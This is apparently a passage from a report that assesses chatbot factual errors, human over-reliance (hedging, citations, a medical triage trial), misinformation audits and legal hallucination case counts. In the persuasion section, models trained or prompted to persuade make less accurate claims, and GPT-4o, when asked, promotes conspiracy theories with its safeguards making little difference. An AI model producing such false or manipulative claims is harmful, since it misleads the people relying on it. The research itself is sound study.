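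Few researchers check whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether rephrasing would remove the error. Yet 19 of the 24 authors they surveyed considered it important to know the difference.

They also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that estimate uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that already expressed doubt, where users least need a warning. When the models were free to say "I don't know", these methods missed half of the confident errors that persisted through every rephrasing. Methods that read a model's internal signals detected such errors better than methods that relied on its wording. Correcting the errors was even harder. Without the instruction, the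 uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when the model had access to the fact, but only 4% when it didn't. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the errors where the model lacked access to the fact. A company choosing a detector for questions about medicines should therefore ask how many of these persistent, confident errors it catches.

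## Testing how far people trust the answers

A wrong dose of tarvexol in a chatbot's answer causes harm only if someone acts on it, and tests of the model alone can't show how often people do. Researchers therefore show people a chatbot's answers and record which ones they accept. In these experiments, people accepted most wrong answers and were poor at telling them from right ones. In a large medical trial, participants also missed correct suggestions from the chatbot.

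### Reported trust and actual reliance

Trust is an attitude that people report, for instance by rating a chatbot from 1 to 5. People can rely on an answer without trusting it. A patient may call chatbots untrustworthy and still take the dose one recommends because there is nobody else to ask.

People over-rely on a chatbot when they accept a wrong answer and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. To measure both, an experimenter needs a chatbot that gets some questions wrong. Participants see its answer and then give their own, and the experimenter counts how often the two match, separately for the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

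Suppose two groups each see 100 answers to yes-or-no questions, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 0% | 50% |

Both groups agreed with the chatbot 80 times, so a study that reported only agreement would show no difference between them. But Group A accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate and gave 56 correct answers, while Group B gave 80.

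A participant who gives the same answer as the chatbot didn't necessarily rely on it, because they might have given that answer anyway. A good experiment therefore includes a group that works without the chatbot.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. To measure people's confidence, they asked 301 US residents to read the models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Each participant judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

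The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that did not reach readers.

On multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may partly reflect the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so readers who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since models and readers faced the same questions.

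A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

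Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A patient who is warned that a dose is doubtful still needs somewhere to look up the correct one.

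### Hedged wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that models of that period systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to over-rely on them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether hedging would help. In the experiment, 404 US crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw a fictional search assistant's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

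One group saw only answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. A fourth group had no AI. The table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracy figures.

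| Group | Participants wrong when the AI was wrong | Participants wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| Half hedged, first person | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Half hedged, impersonal | 59.9% | 11.3% |
| No AI | 35.3% | 22.1% |

For the groups with AI, the middle column shows over-reliance and the last column shows under-reliance. People without AI got 35% of the questions in the middle column wrong, so plain answers raised the error rate by about 32 points. First-person hedges removed nearly half of that increase. This breakdown was exploratory and not part of the researchers' preregistered plan.

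Hedging can also make people less accurate. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from about 33% to 48%, but a hedge on a right answer lowered it from about 95% to 83%. If those effects held for other models, hedging every answer would reduce people's overall accuracy once a model was right more than about 57% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would prevent about 1.5 mistakes per 100 questions and cause about 10.5. That might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer is far worse than missing a right one, as with drug doses. Otherwise, hedges need to match the model's actual chance of error, which is the aim of training models to express uncertainty.

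The same experiment shows why surveys of trust are a poor substitute for measuring behavior. First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the assistant from 81% to 75%, but their ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.86 out of 5. Their stated willingness to use it did fall, from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that optimizes for how much people want to use its product could therefore end up removing the hedges that protect them.

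### Citations and how often people open them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people asked a website their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others came at random from earlier queries. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The results are trust ratings, so they don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

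Another experiment, with 308 US adults in 2024, did measure whether people accepted the answers. An invented assistant answered yes-or-no questions and was right half the time. Some of its answers included links to real, relevant pages.

| What accompanied the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
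| Links and explanation | 80% | 77% |

Links alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers. When answers came with neither links nor explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The linked pages were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover an error in the answer. Links to pages that don't address the claim, which were common in HalluHard, would probably help less.

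Participants clicked on at least one link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants clicked on a link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group. Yet they said they had based 64% to 72% of their final answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have meant that they read the titles of the links. Faulty memory or a wish to seem careful could also explain part of the gap, so surveys that ask people whether they check sources will probably overstate how often they do.

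In both experiments, paid participants answered questions that had no bearing on their lives. People might open more links when their own health is at stake, or fewer when nobody is watching.

### The public and medical decisions

The largest of these experiments tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

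The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's figure for naming conditions comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial.

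| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | About 43% |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't, and no better at choosing what to do. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models received the full scenario. Participants named one in only about a third of their final answers. More than half of the drop from 95% to about a third therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

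Some of the earlier loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the user added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. When two users sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

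The later loss looks like under-reliance, since people left out correct suggestions, but they also had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Urging people to trust the chatbot more would have made them accept more of its wrong suggestions too.

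Tests without people did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Simulated users, like those in HalluHard, can show how a model's errors build up over a conversation, but a company has to test real customers to learn what they will conclude from it.

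The trial has limits. Participants were acting, so they didn't feel the pain or fear of a real emergency, and the scenarios covered only common conditions. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete.

### Later trials and field data

A trial in China may show whether the result holds elsewhere. It compares self-diagnosis using an AI chatbot with self-diagnosis using ordinary internet search. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

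Other trials suggest that the failure is avoidable. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on 68 students who diagnosed written cases. Those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a model's suggestions, which may explain much of the contrast with the public, although the cases and the task also differed. In another trial, which was randomized, members of the public who used a good symptom checker, a program built to assess symptoms, made correct decisions about seeking care 65% of the time, up from 53%. A chatbot that questioned its users more systematically might produce a similar improvement.

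Field data are less reassuring about newer chatbots. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with what users reported about themselves. The advice did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded its models, and GPT-5.2, the newest one covered, did worse in India and Nigeria. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but this result is a reason not to assume that higher scores on knowledge tests bring safer advice. Unsafe advice can also endanger someone other than the user, since about 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations concerned a dependent, such as a child.

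These conversations show what the chatbot advised, but not what people then did. The wider literature has the same gap. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on symptom assessment relied largely on what people said they intended to do. Even *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom-checking website in 2025, recorded users' stated plans to seek care.

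### What people say in surveys

Surveys can cover people's everyday behavior, but they depend on respondents remembering accurately and answering honestly. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 crowdworkers about where they looked for health information. Almost all used search engines, and 63 used chatbots. Respondents rated the sources about equal in quality and trustworthiness.

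Their reported behavior differed more. Of the 63 chatbot users, 12 said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 said they had followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. So users who don't check an answer aren't necessarily acting on it. Some may ignore it or have asked out of curiosity. With only 63 chatbot users, all recruited from a website for paid online tasks, these shares are rough and may not apply to the public in late 2026.

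### Whether better models lead people to check less

*Truthful AI* and NIST both warned that people may rely more on a model as it makes fewer errors. If so, the errors that remain could do more damage. The idea is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect.

There is good evidence that simply having an AI answer makes people check less. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people without AI reported doing their own internet search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers. The assistant was wrong half the time, so high accuracy can't explain the drop. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that even with a good model, people will not focus their checking on its rare errors.

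None of these experiments tested the effect of accuracy itself. To test it, researchers would have to give different groups chatbots with different error rates, let people discover how often the answers were right, and see whether they checked less over time. The medical trial did use models of differing ability, but each person completed at most two scenarios and had little chance to learn how good the model was. Its participants also ignored many correct suggestions, so people don't automatically defer to a capable system.

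The effect is limited because over-reliance cannot exceed 100%. The number of wrong answers that people accept is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the rate of over-reliance. That rate was already 67% with plain answers, so it could rise by a factor of 1.5 at most. If a model cut errors by more than a third, people would accept fewer wrong answers even if they stopped checking altogether. Counting only the mistakes that the AI added, the factor is about two, so errors would have to fall by half. Recent models have improved by more than that on some tests. Better accuracy should therefore reduce harm per question for members of the public who hardly check anyway.

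Where checking works well, however, a small decline in it can let through many more errors. In the earlier hospital example, ten times as many wrong doses got through when the pharmacist's catch rate fell from 99% to 90%. If growing confidence in a new model caused that fall, the model's error rate would have to drop by 90% to keep patients as safe as before. A professional duty to check does not guarantee that people will do it, and some lawyers have filed invented citations.

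Better models may also attract more questions and more serious ones, with no natural limit on either. If the error rate halves but people ask four times as many questions about doses, they will receive twice as many wrong doses. Whether they end up worse off depends on what the chatbot replaces. A correct answer may greatly benefit someone with no doctor nearby, but someone who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist may gain nothing and take on a new risk.

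An organization that depends on human checks can measure this effect. A hospital could insert a few deliberately wrong orders into the pharmacist's queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and record how many the pharmacist catches before and after each model upgrade. If the catch rate falls enough to outweigh the drop in the model's error rate, the upgrade has made patients less safe.

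## Assessing the contribution to misinformation

Reliance experiments measure what one person does with one answer, while misinformation concerns what large numbers of people come to believe. A model can add to misinformation by making its own errors, repeating false claims found online, or writing falsehoods on request. Published figures often combine the three, although each needs a different test.

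### Errors, repeated claims and falsehoods written to order

A chatbot can misinform people without anyone intending to deceive them. For example, a voter might ask for the last day to register and get a date from the previous election. To find errors like this, an assessor needs questions that real people ask, an up-to-date answer key and the version of the chatbot that the public uses.

A chatbot with web search may repeat a false election date from a page planted by people who want to keep voters at home. Its answer would be grounded in a source but not factual. An assessor who uses a fixed list of well-known questions will miss this problem, because the page may be only days old. The assessor has to test the chatbot on new false claims with web search on, record which sites its answers cite, and repeat the test as corrections appear.

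A propagandist might also ask a model to write 50 fake news stories containing the wrong date. This is misuse rather than a failure of factuality, because a model that complies is following instructions. The assessor has to find out whether the model refuses and, if not, how much it adds to what the propagandist could do without it. A model with more knowledge may write better propaganda. Other chatbots can also repeat the stories once they are planted online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output as propagandists have used generative AI.

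### Answers about news and voting

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences, but the broadcasters added a request to use their own material where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

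The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, though a problem didn't have to be a factual error. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included giving no source. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%, which is the more relevant figure for misinformation. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%.

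Problems were most common in answers about stories that were still changing. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 findings in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so its figures describe products that are now more than a year old.

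Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of responses. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, so good sources did not prevent errors.

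Before the US midterm elections, a consultancy tested seven AI products on questions about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. This is lower than Forum AI's 30%, probably more because the questions and the definition of an error differed than because the models changed. In both audits, ChatGPT was considerably more accurate than Claude.

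In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The 5.9% figure is the most useful one here for a safety assessment because it measures possible consequences for voters. Abstention also left users without information. When researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

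*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored repeated answers to 22 of them for factuality, transparency about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but models did give outdated figures as current and present rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking daily reveals changes that a single round of testing would miss.

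### Claims already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from its own catalog. In monthly audits such as *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), testers used ten claims and wrote three prompts for each. One asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes it is true, and the third asks for content promoting it, as a propagandist might. The headline rate of repeated false claims therefore combines failures of factuality with misuse. A chatbot that corrected every claim in response to the first two prompts, but always wrote the requested propaganda, would score 33%.

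NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots stopped declining to answer.

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
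| Repeated it, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. The chatbots gave more good answers as well as more bad ones, and among the prompts they answered, the failure rate rose by about a third. NewsGuard blames web search, which gave the models access to unreliable sites, some of them part of Russian influence operations. This explanation is plausible, but the claims also changed between audits, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

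In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). With ten claims per audit, one unusually hard claim can move the result by several points, so the drop from 35% is weak evidence of progress.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, all less than eight months old. The testers asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, but used no prompt imitating a propagandist. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

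Some answers were hard to grade. The testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunking, which seems right, because many readers would have stopped before the caveat.

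NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which people would often use instead. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it never challenged the falsehood. By these lenient standards, chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Replacing a list of links with a chatbot could therefore reduce exposure to state propaganda, while adding a poor summary could increase it.

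Chatbots check facts better when they are given a reliable correction. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models received summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checking articles. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries. But PolitiFact had already checked the claims, so the experiment doesn't show that models can judge a new rumor themselves.

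From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing each fact check, and asked again afterwards. The analysis, published in August, lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before the fact check was published and six after. One entry can cover several models. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. They no longer did so once the fact check was online, but two Gemini models continued to accept a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission after it had been fact-checked.

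Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the files, and Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a channel for developers. Both objections limit what we can conclude from the trial about ordinary use, but they don't explain the errors about text, such as Grok's claim that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

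### Who chose the questions

Most of these auditors have something to gain from the results, and their choice of questions affects the error rate.

| Audit | Where the questions came from | The auditor's interest |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Audiences, with a request to use the broadcaster's material | Wants control over AI companies' use of news and prominent links to it |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Google autocomplete, plus attacks on Democratic candidates | The consultancy that ran it hopes to apply the findings to AI strategy |
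| NewsGuard | Its own catalog of false claims | Sells ratings and data about unreliable information |
| NPR and NewsGuard | State propaganda that NewsGuard identified | NPR is a news publisher and took part in the EBU audit |
| Full Fact | Claims it was about to debunk, or civic questions it selected | Argues for independent testing of AI, which it provides |

A publisher's finding can be right even if the publisher has an interest in the result. NPR reported that chatbots did better than search engines, and the EBU reported the BBC's improved figures, although neither result helps a publisher's case against AI companies. The companies also have an interest when they object. Google called the NPR questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true, but the test was meant to measure resistance to propaganda. An assessor should use questions from real users to estimate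 how often people encounter errors, and a catalog of false claims to find out how easily a model can be misled.

### Errors that vary and errors that everyone gets

Two models with the same error rate can contribute very differently to misinformation. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separate errors that depend on the form of the prompt from errors that persist whatever the form. They put each multiple-choice question to a model in several versions, for instance with the options in a different order, and measure:

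self-consistency = probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer

A question counts as consistent if the share of pairs of its versions with matching answers is at least 0.8. If nine versions out of ten get one answer and the tenth gets another, 36 of the 45 pairs match, which is exactly 0.8. Each question is then consistently right, consistently wrong, or unstable. An unstable question stays in that group even if its standard version gets the right answer.

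One question concerned a pregnant woman whose doctors were testing her for Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the answer options were reordered. Another version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary test would record the same error for both versions.

On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, changing the prompts moved overall accuracy by less than half a point but changed the answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, an older test of popular misconceptions, errors were mostly persistent. Many of the 16 models were small and are now obsolete, so these proportions are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the method still applies. It resembles the rephrasing test of Kim and colleagues, but it aims to find out how many people will get the same falsehood.

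Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for their registration deadline. In one case, 700 get the right date and the other 300 get wrong dates spread evenly over ten possibilities. Two friends who compare answers will disagree about half the time, and will then know that at least one of them has the wrong date. They may stop trusting the chatbot, even when it is right. In the other case, all 1,000 get the same wrong date. Comparing answers or asking again will seem to confirm it, so a shared false belief can spread. If people then repeat the date online, other chatbots may find it and cite it.

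Unstable errors can still do serious damage, since the 300 people given different wrong dates may all miss the deadline. These errors are also less random than they look, because people who already believe a rumor tend to ask leading questions and so may all get a false answer that more skeptical users never see. Answers can also vary by language. NPR describes research in *Nature* that found language models gave more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

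For each important question, an assessor should therefore try about ten phrasings, some of them leading, in every language that users speak. The assessor should report the overall error rate and the share of answers that give the most common falsehood. Running the questions on rival chatbots is also useful, because when several give the same wrong answer, as with the Ryanair picture, a user who seeks a second opinion from one of them will get the same falsehood. Detection software may also miss a falsehood that a chatbot repeats consistently, since Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods mostly detect inconsistency.

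### Persuasion and accuracy

Conversation with a model can change what people believe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

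Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. With this instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from nearly four-fifths to about three-fifths.

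Nobody had asked for falsehoods in those conversations, so this result falls between misuse and ordinary error. A campaign that wanted only honest arguments could still spread false ones. The experiments don't show that the false claims persuaded people. In one further test, a model told to use deceptive information made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model asked for many facts runs out of reliable ones. Anyone who deploys a model to persuade should measure its accuracy under the instructions it will use to persuade, because its score as a neutral assistant may be too high.

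Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. These conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average compared with conversations about an unrelated topic, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

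The difference in accuracy probably comes from the task. Well-known conspiracy theories have detailed rebuttals, so the model had plenty of true material to use, while the political experiments required it to argue for whichever side it was given. A later study by Costello and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), tested this more directly by telling GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy theory.

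### From false answers to changed beliefs

Neither the audits nor the persuasion experiments show that chatbots have made the public more misinformed. The audits counted false outputs but did not measure what people came to believe. The experiments measured belief, but in paid participants who had agreed to a conversation designed by researchers.

Evidence on ordinary information-seeking is more reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed voters around the 2024 general election and then ran randomized trials with 2,858 people (described in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the paper from this work, estimates that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In the trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot came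 to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and improved about as much as people who used internet search. The trials covered established issues with plenty of reliable sources, so the result may not hold for a day-old rumor.

A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect on a population can be than a chatbot's false-claim rate. According to the Reuters Institute survey that Advanced Television cites, 10% of respondents now use chatbots for news. Suppose that 5% of those users ask about a particular false claim, that 28% of them get an answer repeating it, and that half of these believe it. The 5% and the half are invented, and the 28% is NewsGuard's rate, which is probably too high for ordinary questions. Together, the four figures give 0.07% of the population, or 35,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. Some of them already believed the claim, and others would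 have found it through a search engine. The effect also depends on the claim, since 35,000 people with the wrong registration deadline could decide a close election, but a mistaken idea about a monastery would probably change very little.

To measure the effect directly, researchers could give randomly chosen people free access to a chatbot for several weeks before an election, then ask everyone in the study about new false claims. They would also need to record what the chatbot told each person and include claims that it often repeats. If people with access believed more of the false claims than people without it, that would be evidence of harm to public knowledge. If they believed fewer, the chatbot's corrections would have outweighed its errors.

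## Reading the record of harm from deployed systems

Incident records describe what happened after a false answer reached someone, whereas experiments show how a model could mislead people. The largest record of incidents involving false output lists more than 2,300 court cases. Such a total is easy to misread because it depends on what the compiler counts as an incident and leaves out both the uses of AI that went well and the errors that nobody noticed. It also rarely shows that a false statement caused the harm.

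### How an error becomes an entry

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

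An invented citation therefore enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. In most of the recorded cases, somebody caught the error before a judge relied on it. An invented precedent that went unnoticed and decided a case would do more damage, but the database would not include it.

Incident lists can also include cases that don't belong. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents.

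Definitions explain much of the difference between counts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a tear-jerking victim statement. The judges condemned the practice, and the reported problem was how the officer produced the statement rather than a false fact in it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 for the whole UK by including suspected cases.

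None of these counts has a denominator. Charlotin recorded 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, but nobody knows how many documents written with AI were filed in that quarter. If there were 100,000, about one in 270 led to an entry. If there were 10 million, it was about one in 27,000. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", which is a fair description of the cases he can see.

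### The total and the trend

Voss's figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 is almost certainly the worldwide total. The database held 1,545 cases from all countries on June 4, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 1,633 in late June, according to freeCodeCamp. The US total was only 1,492 even in October, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list.

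The table shows the worldwide total over time. The figures for 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from Robert.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | – |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
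| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

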